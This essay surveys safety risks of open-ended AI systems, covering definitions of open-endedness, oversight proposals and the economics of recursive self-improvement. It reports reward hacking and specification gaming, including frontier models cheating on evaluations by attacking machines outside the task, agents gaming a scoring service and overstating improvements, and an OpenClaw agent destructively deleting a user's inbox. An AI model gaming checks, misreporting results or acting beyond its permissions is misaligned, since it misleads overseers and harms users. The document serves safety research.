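# Safety risks of open-ended AI systems

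## What open-ended systems are and how they can go wrong

An open-ended process keeps producing new things without settling into repetition. The standard example is biological evolution, which has produced new forms of life over billions of years. Human science and technology have a similar history. Researchers in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in computers, have long tried to write open-ended programs. Machine learning researchers have since taken up this aim, partly because they hope such programs could invent better AI.

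AI developers usually pick a measure of success, such as the share of images a program labels correctly, and adjust the program until the measure is high. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) call this directed search in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. They contrast it with open-ended search, in which the developer sets up conditions that might produce variety and complexity, and then sees what emerges.

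*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) gave a formal definition of "open-ended", a term people had long used loosely. Eight Google DeepMind researchers wrote the position paper, which they presented at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They claim that any artificial superhuman intelligence, meaning a system that outperforms every human at a wide range of tasks, must be open-ended because it has to keep making new discoveries. They doubt that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, will reach that level by training on ever bigger fixed datasets, and propose combining them with open-ended algorithms. The paper also includes a section on the dangers.

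### The definition

On this definition a system is open-ended, for a given observer, if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable. An artifact can be anything the observer is able to examine: a program, a proof, a new version of an agent, or a policy, which is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. The observer is a person or a model that has seen the artifacts up to some time t and tries to predict the one that will appear at a later time T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error of that prediction and E for the average over whatever chance there is in the system. Novelty is then the condition

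∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words: stop the observer's learning at any moment, pick any future artifact, and there will be a still later one that is harder to predict. Learnability is the condition

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Here the artifact stays the same, and an observer who has seen more of the history must predict it better than one who has seen less. Hughes and colleagues admit that this is strict, since the prediction error has to fall with every additional artifact, and they suggest a looser version that allows it to rise occasionally.

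A television showing only static fails the novelty condition. At first the observer learns how the random values are distributed, and the predictions improve. Once the observer knows the distribution, the remaining error is due to chance. The expected error is then the same for a frame an hour from now as for the next frame, so later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone instead keeps switching the television to a random channel, each with its own arbitrary distribution, every switch may surprise the observer. But past channels carry no information about the next one, so a longer history does not reduce the error, and the system fails the learnability condition.

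POET, a system from 2019, passes the tests of novelty and learnability for a human observer. It evolves simulated obstacle courses together with the agents that must cross them. The courses are novel because random changes keep producing terrain that the observer could not have predicted. Each change is small, so the observer can learn what a course looks like now from its ancestry.

The simplest process with this structure is a random walk, in which a dot moves along a line in random steps with mean 0 and variance 1. The observer sees every position and measures error as squared distance. The best guess for any future position is the present one, and the expected error equals the number of steps still to come. An observer at time 10 therefore expects an error of 2 for time 12 and an error of 10 for time 20. Positions further off are always harder to predict, so the walk is novel. After watching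 until time 15, the same observer expects an error of only 5 for time 20, so the walk is also learnable. Both conditions hold at every time, so the walk counts as open-ended.

The dot meets this definition, though few people would call it inventive. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) makes the same criticism more generally, pointing out that an agent can keep generating novel and learnable policies without learning anything that helps it perform better. The paper instead considers the minimum information about the environment that an agent needs to reach each level of expected reward. It calls an environment open-ended if some agent can keep raising its expected reward so that this minimum grows at a steady rate. An environment with n possible actions can't be open-ended, because identifying the best action takes at most log n units of information.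 So far the theory covers only bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward. Unlike the definition from Hughes and colleagues, this one requires improvement. Neither definition distinguishes useful artifacts from harmful ones.

Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. To a strong human player, the policies that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, produced during training were novel, since they included winning moves that professionals would hardly ever make, and learnable, since players improved by studying them. An oracle who already knew the perfect strategy would find nothing new in them. An average player would be surprised early on but would then be unable to follow or learn from such strange play. Hughes and colleagues accept this consequence of their definition. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI*, a 2025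 position paper, also notes the subjectivity and adopts the definition anyway.

Whether a system is open-ended also depends on how long it is observed. AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, stopped producing much that was new after about a month of training, so it was open-ended only for that period. The observer's memory matters too. A machine that forgets less than people do might keep finding its own output learnable long after humans had stopped following it, which is why Hughes and colleagues treat human observers as the ones who count for safety. They also caution that a system can keep surprising experts and still leave large gaps in what it has explored. For example, other researchers found simple strategies that amateurs could use to beat rebuilt versions of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor.

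### Three levels, two gaps

An unpredictable artifact may also do unpredicted harm, but unpredictability alone does not explain why a system would differ from what its designer intended. To explain this, Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels. The ideal objective is what the designer wants, including the unspoken wish that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentive is what the search process actually rewards. The agent incentive is what the resulting agent in effect pursues, if it can itself learn.

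Specification gaming arises from the gap between the ideal objective and the explicit incentive. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. This behaviour is also called reward hacking or objective hacking.

The best-known case is a boat-racing agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016). The game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went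 the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The learning algorithm worked correctly, in that it found a way to score highly. Krakovna and colleagues put AlphaGo's Move 37, which astonished Go experts, on the same spectrum as a robot arm that flipped a Lego block over instead of stacking it. Both solutions were unexpected, but they differed in how well the objective matched what people wanted. A weaker algorithm might never find a loophole in the objective, so a specification that has worked for years can fail when someone trains a better agent on it.

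Evolutionary programs exploit such loopholes too, even when no one has written down a score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand stories of this and other surprises. In one, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and compete, from evolving to copy themselves faster. He had the system pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment, and delete any mutant that was faster than its parent. Speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the surviving organisms carried code that halted copying whenever those inputs appeared, so they passed the test but copied quickly outside it.

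Ofria then made the test inputs random, like those in the normal environment. Organisms evolved that performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors had. Removing the organisms that copied quickly in the test had been enough to produce different behaviour in the test and the normal environment, even though no organism had any notion of a test.

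Goal misgeneralization is a mismatch one level down, between the explicit incentive and the agent incentive, and it can occur even when the reward is exactly correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent learned to go right, so when the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

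Goal misgeneralization differs from ordinary failure because the agent remains competent. An agent that loses its abilities in a new setting can only cause accidents, while one that keeps them can use them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues define pursuing a goal by comparing two explanations of an agent's behaviour, that it is optimizing some reward function or that it is a device following a fixed rule. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its behaviour is still more probable under the first explanation than under the second.

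In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent go for the coin far more often. The game had already been generating a new layout for each level, but those layouts never separated the coin from the right-hand wall. Variety helps when it separates the goal from its stand-in, and to do that on purpose, a designer must first suspect that the two are linked.

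### Current models

The agents in these stories were tiny by today's standards, but specification gaming has persisted as models have grown. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports on tests in which models had to find a hidden string by hacking a simulated system within set limits. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking machines outside the task. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

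It is less clear whether the problem grows with capability. AISI found no such trend and suspects that the details of training matter more. But *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) covers five other suites of agent tests in which violations generally became more common from one model release to the next, up to the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Those rates also depend on how many opportunities for violations the tasks contain, so they are weak evidence about the models themselves.

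*BAITBENCH* (2026) deals with that difficulty by planting a known shortcut in every task. Seven leading agents gamed the specification in 57.1 percent of runs, and prompts stressing validity lowered the figure by only 6.2 percentage points. These results show what agents do when a shortcut is available, but they are little evidence of how often ordinary work contains one. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found less gaming on research tasks without planted shortcuts. It gave a clean run a score of 1 and a run with one instance of gaming 0.5. On a benchmark of language-model training, six models had average scores between 0.77 and 0.96, which means that fewer than half of each model's runs contained any gaming. But across 119 runs on three benchmarks, only 16 to 29 percent of the improvements the agents claimed were real.

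Goal misgeneralization is harder to count because researchers have to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. DeepMind (2022) argued that it can occur in any learning system, including language models. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) showed that, in small grid worlds, it still arises when agents train on randomly varied environments. It arose less when the training method selected environments with high regret, where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. Hughes and colleagues count this kind of automatic environment design among the open-ended algorithms, so open-ended methods can sometimes narrow the second gap.

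### Why open-ended search widens the first gap

Ecoffet and colleagues point out that in directed search, developers can nearly always translate what they want directly into a reward. A developer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. The translation can go wrong, as it did in the boat race, but anyone can compare the score with the aim and see the mismatch. In open-ended search, there is often no score that can be compared with the aim in this way. A developer hoping for general intelligence might reward survival or novelty, on the theory that this will eventually produce intelligence. Ecoffet and colleagues call such an incentive a "speculative hypothesis" about which creative forces will lead to good results. They compare the developer to an economic regulator, who sets the rules but does not choose the products.

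Their main example is biological evolution, which they treat as if someone had set it up to produce beneficial general intelligence. Evolution explicitly rewarded only survival and reproduction, but it still produced human minds with aims of their own. People feel hunger and sexual desire, which helped their ancestors reproduce, but they also use birth control. In rich countries, more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

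Ecoffet and colleagues do not regard this second gap as simply a defect. If humans devoted themselves to leaving as many descendants as possible, much of what they value on reflection, such as justice, love and creative work, would vanish as inefficient. Most work on AI safety instead tries to tie an agent closely to its objective. That is plainly right in CoinRun, where the reward was correct and departing from it could only hurt. But when the explicit incentive is a guess, departing from it might turn out better or worse. Evolution is weak support for optimism about such departures, because it is a single case and the people who judge its outcome good are products of it.

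Attempts to steer systems that have already evolved have had mixed results. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and selection for tameness produced friendly foxes within 30 generations. But the cane toads released in Australia badly damaged local ecosystems and did nothing to solve the problem they were meant to address.

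## The case for developing open-endedness and safety together

Hughes and colleagues argue that researchers should pursue safety and open-endedness "in tandem", because the right safeguards may depend on the design of the system. They want AI developers to use the freedom they have while they are still designing their open-ended systems. The fox breeders had less freedom because they had to start from animals that evolution had already produced. Hughes and colleagues sort the dangers by the steps through which knowledge passes between AI and people, and they treat each step as a place where designers could build in a safeguard.

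### Five areas of risk

Open-ended systems create knowledge that gives people new powers, and some of it will be dual-use, meaning that it can be used for harm as well as good. The danger grows when the system acts on its discoveries instead of handing them to a person, because specification gaming and goal misgeneralization then have direct effects. Hughes and colleagues regard open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration, the process by which a reinforcement learning agent tries new actions in order to learn. They hope to borrow two remedies from reinforcement learning: safe exploration, which keeps an agent away from dangerous situations while it learns, and impact regularization, which penalizes side effects on its surroundings. It is uncertain whether either would work here, because both need some prior idea of what counts as dangerous or as a side effect, and that is hard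 to supply for a system meant to produce things nobody foresaw.

The most advanced open-ended systems no longer act only in narrow simulations, as they did when Hughes and colleagues wrote in 2024. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) describes an incident with OpenClaw, an AI agent that had access to a user's real email. The user had told it to ask for confirmation before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed the contents and dropped that instruction. The agent then began deleting the inbox, and the user could not stop it remotely. Nobody had attacked the system. OpenClaw is at most a forerunner of a fully open-ended system, but the case shows how a clear constraint can fail when the memory that holds it changes.

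People can oversee only what they at least partly understand, and an open-ended system's artifacts become more complex as it runs. One remedy is interpretability research, which studies how a model arrives at its outputs. With 2024 methods, this would have taken a formidable effort for every subject the system entered, so Hughes and colleagues look to automated interpretability, in which AI produces the explanations. But to keep up with a system that could discover anything, the explaining AI would have to be able to explain anything, which they concede is a sizeable challenge. Developers could also prefer designs that are easier to understand, or give the system the goal of teaching its observers. One such proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge.

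Understanding a system is not enough to steer it. A developer can redirect an ordinary reinforcement learning agent by changing its reward, but an open-ended system often has no well-defined objective to change. People could instead choose which artifacts the system builds on, as visitors did on Picbreeder, a website for evolving pictures. Since nobody can look at everything, the system would also have to alert people to unexpected and possibly important artifacts. Researchers have studied objectives that keep a person in control of a single agent, but Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that directing an open-ended system towards any objective without ending its open-endedness is still an open problem. The lack of a solution also limits usefulness, since a system exploring all of mathematics without direction may end up producing only obscure theorems.

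Society also has to adapt to what the system produces. New artifacts could harm the arrangements by which communities, markets and states cooperate, and feedback loops could cause these arrangements to fail suddenly, as in stock market flash crashes. Hughes and colleagues want decision-makers to anticipate such effects and to change the rules quickly once an artifact has appeared. Governments that act early know little about the effects, but if they wait to learn more, an undesirable technology may become entrenched. They call for a balance between acting early and waiting but don't explain how to find it.

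Finally, a combined system may be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. For example, two systems that are each open-ended alone could interact so that neither remains open-ended. They would then stop making progress and lose the ability to respond to new problems. Hughes and colleagues call solutions to such emergent effects "still elusive". Because some failures may be impossible to foresee, they want safety to be anti-fragile, a term from the writer Nassim Taleb for things that grow stronger under stress. People and AI together would monitor for new risks, coordinate a quick response and become better prepared after each failure. This can work when failures are survivable and noticeable. The loss of an inbox meets both conditions, but an irreversible failure would leave no chance to apply the lesson.

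Hughes and colleagues call solving these problems a minimum specification for any open-ended system worth building. Agreeing on the details of such a specification has proved hard. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes a working group at an October 2026 event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. Its task was to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor, would make sense. The members' conditions ranged from reducing cyber vulnerabilities to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer, who took part, thinks the list was so varied because the members had different pictures of what would happen.

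### The learnability argument

The main argument for pursuing safety and open-endedness together is that a system must stay understandable to people to remain open-ended for them, and oversight requires the same understanding. If a system's artifacts become too complex for people to follow, seeing more of them stops helping people predict later ones. The system is then no longer learnable for people, and so no longer open-ended for them. Developers would therefore need to do much of the same work to make the system safe as to make it useful.

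The conclusion follows from the definition, but a system that no longer counts as open-ended can keep running. Hughes and colleagues illustrate their definition with a system that keeps designing aircraft. A mouse might find the designs novel but could never grasp the principles behind them, so the system is not open-ended for the mouse, even though the aircraft could still fly. Conitzer imagines people in a similar position, with an AI that uses concepts they cannot grasp. Even if the AI consulted them, they could not give a useful opinion, much as a dog that has never been abroad cannot help its owner choose between moving to Japan and Turkey.

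Learnability also may not help observers predict a harmful artifact before it appears. It requires predictions to keep improving, but not to reach any particular accuracy by then. In the random walk described earlier, the next step is as uncertain after a million steps as after one. If any step above a certain size did damage, the walk would still be learnable, but observers could never tell from its history when the next harmful step was coming. Hughes and colleagues say they have formalized a remark by Lisa Soros, an open-endedness researcher, that such systems surprise their observers in a way that "makes sense in retrospect". Understanding in retrospect is good enough for a new Go strategy, but not for a discovery that helps someone make a biological weapon.

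A further problem is that the observer's loss function, which measures how wrong a prediction was, can leave out harm. Hughes and colleagues use it to represent what the observer finds interesting. Someone who scores predictions of new aircraft only on speed and range could learn to predict both very well and still have no idea which designs will break up in the air. The system would count as learnable because the loss function doesn't measure the harm. The definition also requires the observer to fix the loss function before knowing anything about the system. This rule prevents observers from making a dull system look open-ended, but it also means that they must decide what to watch for before seeing what the system makes. They are most likely to leave out kinds of harm that nobody expected.

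The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one Hughes and colleagues draw. People must be able to follow a system to oversee it in an informed way, but this does not make the system safe. A developer who accepts this might still keep people involved in the research process, as Weston and Foerster (2025) propose in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They consider autonomous self-improvement "fraught with danger" and would rather build AI that is good at doing research with people, from forming ideas to running experiments, so that both the people and the AI improve.

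### Recursive Superintelligence

Some of the people behind these ideas are now building such systems. Recursive Superintelligence, a startup with offices in London and San Francisco, launched publicly on 13 May 2026 with fewer than 30 staff and more than $650 million in funding, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). Its co-founders include Tim Rocktäschel, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with Hughes, and Jeff Clune, who wrote with Ecoffet and Lehman about the tension between control and creativity. The company says that AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms is the fastest path to superintelligence.

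Rocktäschel borrows the novelist Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", a point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reports that the company wants to break through this barrier by fully automating the scientific method, beginning with AI research. This plan is in tension with the 2024 paper's goal of systems that help human observers keep up. Automation might help people absorb new knowledge, but it could also widen the gap between what machines discover and what people understand.

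Recursive's first model, released in October 2026, is a small coding model called Flint that runs on a laptop. *Introducing Flint* describes how the company's automated research system, the Eureka Machine, proposes ideas, implements and tests them, and uses the results to decide what to try next. The system contributed to nearly every part of Flint, which a small team of people and agents built from scratch in under four months. Against common practice, the system compressed the model's output layer to 4 bits per number. After further training to recover accuracy, the compressed model scored within 0.7 points of the 16-bit version. Users can check Flint's speed and scores without knowing why the compression worked. Since an artifact can be useful to people who do not understand it, usefulness alone may not lead developers to do the work that safety needs.

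Clune's 2026 essay, *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, gives three reasons. First, he argues that the benefits probably outweigh the risks, since superintelligence could cure all diseases, create abundance, repair humanity's relationship with the environment and give everyone a nearly free personal education. Second, humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should help build it well. Third, open-ended algorithms can make AI safer. Clune acknowledges "tremendous risks" and says he has lost sleep over the question for years. He also says that Recursive will put safety first and increase its efforts as the technology grows more powerful. He does not say in the essay what finding would make the company stop.

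Clune's claim about benefits is a judgement that he does not try to quantify. The claim of inevitability is easier to examine because it concerns how developers respond to one another. Conitzer models this as a game in which two players, who might be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts it gains a benefit of 1 and the other gains nothing from it, but both are exposed to an expected damage of r. Conitzer considers two extreme cases. In one, a second project adds its own damage to that of the first. In the other, it adds none, for example because such projects either always end in catastrophe or never do.

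| | Damage adds up | Damage does not add up |
|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − 2r for each | 1 − r for each |
| Only one starts | 1 − r for the starter, −r for the other | 1 − r for the starter, −r for the other |
| Neither starts | 0 for each | 0 for each |

If damage adds up, starting changes a player's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other player does. When r is below 1/2, both players start and both gain. When r is between 1/2 and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by starting but both would be better off if neither did. With r at 3/4, for instance, both start and each ends up with −1/2 instead of 0. When r is above 1, starting hurts the player who starts, so a player who understood the game would not start.

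The outcome is less certain if the damage is no greater when both players start than when only one does. With r = 3/2, a player whose rival has started does better by joining in, which gives −1/2, than by holding back, which gives −3/2. If the rival holds back, starting gives −1/2 and holding back gives 0. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which both start and one in which neither does, and both players prefer the second. Conitzer compares the players to neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one neighbour lights candles anyway, the other loses nothing further by lighting some too. They might have begun doing this when only tiny candles were sold, and continued after large ones replaced them.

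In this version of the game, the belief that self-improving AI is inevitable helps to make it so. Each player starts because it expects the other to, and neither would start if both expected restraint. Conitzer thinks the players should be able to coordinate on the safer course. The model has only two identical players and one number for risk, so it cannot show that real companies and governments would manage this. It also leaves out Clune's hope that careful developers will make the technology less dangerous. Recursive's work could be worthwhile if it lowers r for everyone, but acting on the same reasoning could increase the risk if it only adds another project or hurries rivals.

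There may still be time to coordinate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) models the loops in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Whether progress accelerates depends on how strongly each step in a loop responds to the one before. The paper's rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening.

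### Open-ended search as a safety tool

Clune's claim that open-ended algorithms can make AI safer rests on methods that search for a model's weaknesses. Samvelyan and colleagues introduced one of them, Rainbow Teaming, in 2024. It uses an evolutionary algorithm to generate test prompts. Language models produce variations on existing prompts and judge the results, and the search keeps prompts that are effective at exposing failures and different from one another. This variety makes the search more likely to reveal weaknesses that the testers had not thought of, whereas a search for only the most effective prompt might keep finding the same weakness.

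Automated Capability Discovery, which Lu, Hu and Clune presented in 2025, is a broader test of what a model can do. One model acts as a scientist and invents tasks for another model, or for itself, to find out where it succeeds and fails. Clune reports that these methods automatically find surprising capabilities and failures in leading models, and that developers can use the findings to understand and patch the weaknesses. This is an advantage over a fixed list of tests, which covers only what its writers expected. But a model also judges the results, so any failure it doesn't recognize will go unreported.

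More recent work has moved from finding failures to fixing them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted while largely preserving the models' general abilities. These results support Clune's claim, at least for failures that public benchmarks can already measure.

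However, the automated researchers can also game a specification. Anthropic had agents study how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The agents could not see the correct answers and had to send their predictions to a separate scoring service, but they still found ways to raise their scores without solving the intended problem. Limiting submissions suppressed this only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and went back to the same tricks. They found so many ways around the intended problem on mathematics and coding tasks that Anthropic used those tasks only to check whether ideas developed on other data carried over.

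Conitzer welcomes some help from AI with alignment research but objects to handing the research over completely. If people did that, their last piece of alignment work would be building the system that takes over the research, and they would have to get it right without a clear idea of the dangers ahead. Conitzer calls relying on such a handover a "Hail Mary" approach, but considers it better than nothing if self-improvement is going to start anyway.

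Sheth and colleagues accept that open-ended methods can make models more robust, and they recommend using them to look for weaknesses. But they argue that open-ended systems still need safety analysis, because the mechanisms that help a system adapt and discover can also produce failures that are harder to predict. Rainbow Teaming tests a model that stays the same while its developers study the results, but if an agent keeps rewriting itself, the test conditions may no longer apply by the time they finish.

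## The case for solving safety before deployment

If an agent can outgrow its tests, passing them once is not enough to make it safe to release. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) made this the central claim of *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, a position paper for a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference. In July 2026 they presented a revised version at ICML under a firmer title, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*.

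The developer of an ordinary model can expect test results to hold after release, since users get the same model that the developer tested. An open-ended system keeps producing new artifacts after release, and these may differ from anything the developer tested. Sheth and colleagues imagine a system that makes scientific discoveries, including the recipe for a dangerous new virus. The developers could have learned little about that discovery from the harmless ones that came before it.

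They also argue that defining safety as the absence of errors no longer works. An error is a departure from intended behaviour, and nobody can say in advance how an unforeseen artifact should behave. Following safety engineering, they instead define safety as the ability to systematically identify, assess and mitigate risks. On this view, a developer who runs a high-stakes system without risk management is already taking a risk, even if nothing has gone wrong.

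An agent can change after its release even if nobody retrains the model inside it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, describe an agent that learns through its memory while its language model stays frozen. It stores a summary of each attempt at a task, with a score Q for how useful that memory has been. After using a memory it receives a reward r and updates the score:

Q_new = Q_old + α(r − Q_old)

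With a learning rate α of 0.2, for instance, one success worth a reward of 1 raises a memory's score from 0.5 to 0.6. The agent favours memories that have high scores and are relevant to the task, so its behaviour changes even though its model stays the same. A certificate for the model would not cover these changes. And because the score depends only on the reward, a memory of gaming the specification could score as high as a memory of doing the task properly. Zhang and colleagues prove that the scores converge on average to the true expected reward, but they assume that the mix of tasks stays the same. A system that kept inventing new tasks for itself would violate that assumption.

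### Seven risks

Sheth and colleagues list seven risks, beginning with unpredictability. They derive it from the novelty condition, under which some later artifact is always harder to predict. In ordinary reinforcement learning, they argue, the reward gives people some basis for prediction, because a trained agent is more likely to do things that score highly. This contrast is weaker than it looks, since the designers of the boat race knew the reward exactly and still did not foresee that the agent would circle in a lagoon to collect points.

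The next risk, drawn from Ecoffet and colleagues, is a tension between creativity and control. The paper adds that guidance goes out of date. A rule against sending emails without permission does little once an agent has learned to use a messaging app, so somebody has to keep revising the rules as the agent and its surroundings change.

Misalignment, the third risk, means that a system pursues goals its designers did not want. An open-ended system's goals may change during its lifetime, so a system found to be aligned last month may no longer be. Hughes and colleagues warned that safe parts can also combine into an unsafe system. For example, agents that do not aim to hurt anyone may still face incentives that force each to harm the others, like the players in Conitzer's Prisoner's Dilemma.

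Poor traceability makes it hard to find out what went wrong. A run may depend on responses from people or websites that nobody can reproduce. Investigators could change one starting condition and run the system again, but a small early difference spreads through all the later artifacts, and its effects are hard to separate from those of the system's random choices. Developers who kept every artifact and random number could replay a run that took place in a simulation, but not one that involved live people.

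The other three risks are high costs for speculative returns, trade-offs between competing priorities, and harm to society. People might not be able to absorb new artifacts as fast as they arrive, or might not notice that a complex one is useless. Courts would have to decide whether developers are to blame for behaviour that nobody designed. Sheth and colleagues also worry that people could get used to a system's gradually shifting values, so that society adapts to the AI when it should be the other way round.

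### From novelty to danger

The definition of open-endedness concerns only prediction error. A program that composed ever stranger melodies could satisfy both conditions without endangering anyone, and a program that always deletes the same important file is harmful but perfectly predictable. Novelty makes harm harder to rule out, but it is not by itself a reason to expect harm. Sheth and colleagues concede in the 2026 version that misalignment does not follow from the definition.

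That version also expresses the failure of certification as a formula, which compares the estimated risk at one time with the estimated risk at a later time. Both estimates are based on what the observer knows at the earlier time, so the formula describes an observer who can already see that the future looks more dangerous. For example, an engineer who expects a bridge to be sound today and unsafe next winter knows enough not to approve it for next winter. Sheth and colleagues are mainly worried about a system that looks safe on all present evidence but later proves unsafe. To capture this case, the formula would have to base the later estimate on what the observer knows by then.

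A further difficulty is that the novelty condition is about an observer who stops learning, whereas a real overseer keeps watching. Such an overseer needs to know how well anyone can predict the next artifact, and the definition does not settle whether this gets easier or harder. In the random walk with steps of variance 1, the expected error for the next step stays at 1 forever. Suppose instead that the step at time s has variance s, so that the steps tend to get bigger. The best guess for any future position is still the present one, and at time t the expected error for a later time T is

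(t + 1) + (t + 2) + … + T

At time 10, the observer expects an error of 11 + 12 = 23 for time 12 and 155 for time 20. After watching until time 15, the same observer expects an error of only 90 for time 20. Because later positions are harder to predict and a longer history helps, this walk also counts as open-ended. But even though the overseer makes the best possible use of everything seen so far, the error for the next step is t + 1, which grows from 11 at time 10 to 1,001 at time 1,000.

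An open-ended system can also become easier to oversee over time. If the step at time s has variance 1/s, both conditions hold and the next-step error shrinks towards zero. Whether people can keep up therefore depends on the particular system, and a developer would have to measure it.

### A trade-off and some remedies

Sheth and colleagues propose a trilemma between speed, novelty and safety, in which a developer has to limit one of the three to suit the application. A game or an art project can give up some safety for fast and varied output. An industrial control system has to be quick and reliable but needs less novelty. In drug discovery, safety comes first, and they acknowledge that both speed and novelty may then suffer. For this trilemma, they define safety as keeping to constraints set in advance, which fits poorly with their argument that nobody can specify an open-ended system's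 errors in advance.

These examples support the trilemma but do not prove it, though it makes sense if checking is the bottleneck. Suppose reviewers have 40 hours a week. If a familiar kind of artifact takes an hour to check, they can approve up to 40 a week. If more novel artifacts take four hours each, the system must slow down to ten a week or release some unchecked. On this reading, better checking tools would ease the trade-off by allowing more novelty at the same speed.

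Many of the proposed remedies are meant to supply such tools. In hierarchical oversight, a monitor that uses little compute checks every artifact and passes suspicious ones to a a person or a model that uses more compute. Since a fixed monitor might fall behind, Sheth and colleagues suggest an open-ended overseer that evolves alongside the system it watches. They also suggest using another open-ended system to generate harmful artifacts ahead of time, so that developers could intervene if the main system came close to one. However, an open-ended overseer would itself be unpredictable, and a system that searches for harmful artifacts could find the virus recipe its developers wanted to avoid.

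Constrained exploration would instead keep the search within a distance ε of accepted behaviour. If the limit applies to each step from the latest artifact, many small steps can still lead anywhere. If it applies to the distance from a fixed starting point, an observer who always guesses that point is never wrong by more than ε. Later artifacts can still be harder to predict than earlier ones, but the increases in difficulty must eventually become tiny. Sheth and colleagues say that a constrained system remains open-ended because it can explore whatever space is left. That can be true under the definition, but the discoveries that justified building the system may lie outside that space.

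Sheth and colleagues also propose a complexity budget, which would keep artifacts simple enough for people to understand and evaluate. Developers could raise or lower the budget as they learned more. Simple artifacts can still be dangerous, however. For actions with serious consequences, such as scientific experiments, Sheth and colleagues would restrict the system to a realistic simulation until people can anticipate the outcomes.

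Finally, developers would keep evaluating the system while it runs. The tests would become harder as the system became more capable, and testers would attack the whole process as well as its separate parts, for instance by building an environment designed to make the system produce something unsafe. This remedy follows most directly from the argument about certification. It also requires repeated work, because each round of tests supports conclusions only about the system as it was at the time.

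### The OpenClaw cases

The 2026 version draws on real incidents involving OpenClaw, the agent that deleted a user's emails. OpenClaw is open-source software that connects a language model to the user's messaging apps, files and command line. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a web page by Bau Lab at Northeastern University, plain-text files define each agent's personality, operating rules and long-term memory. The agent can edit all of these files, including SOUL.md, which the lab compares to a constitution. Such an agent could in principle drift far from what its owner set up.

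In practice, such agents showed little initiative, at least in early 2026. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to break them. People initiated most of the agents' actions. The agents could use scheduled wake-ups to pursue longer projects alone, but they very rarely did, and asked for detailed instructions instead. Software bugs may explain part of this, though the researchers saw no more initiative after an update fixed some of them.

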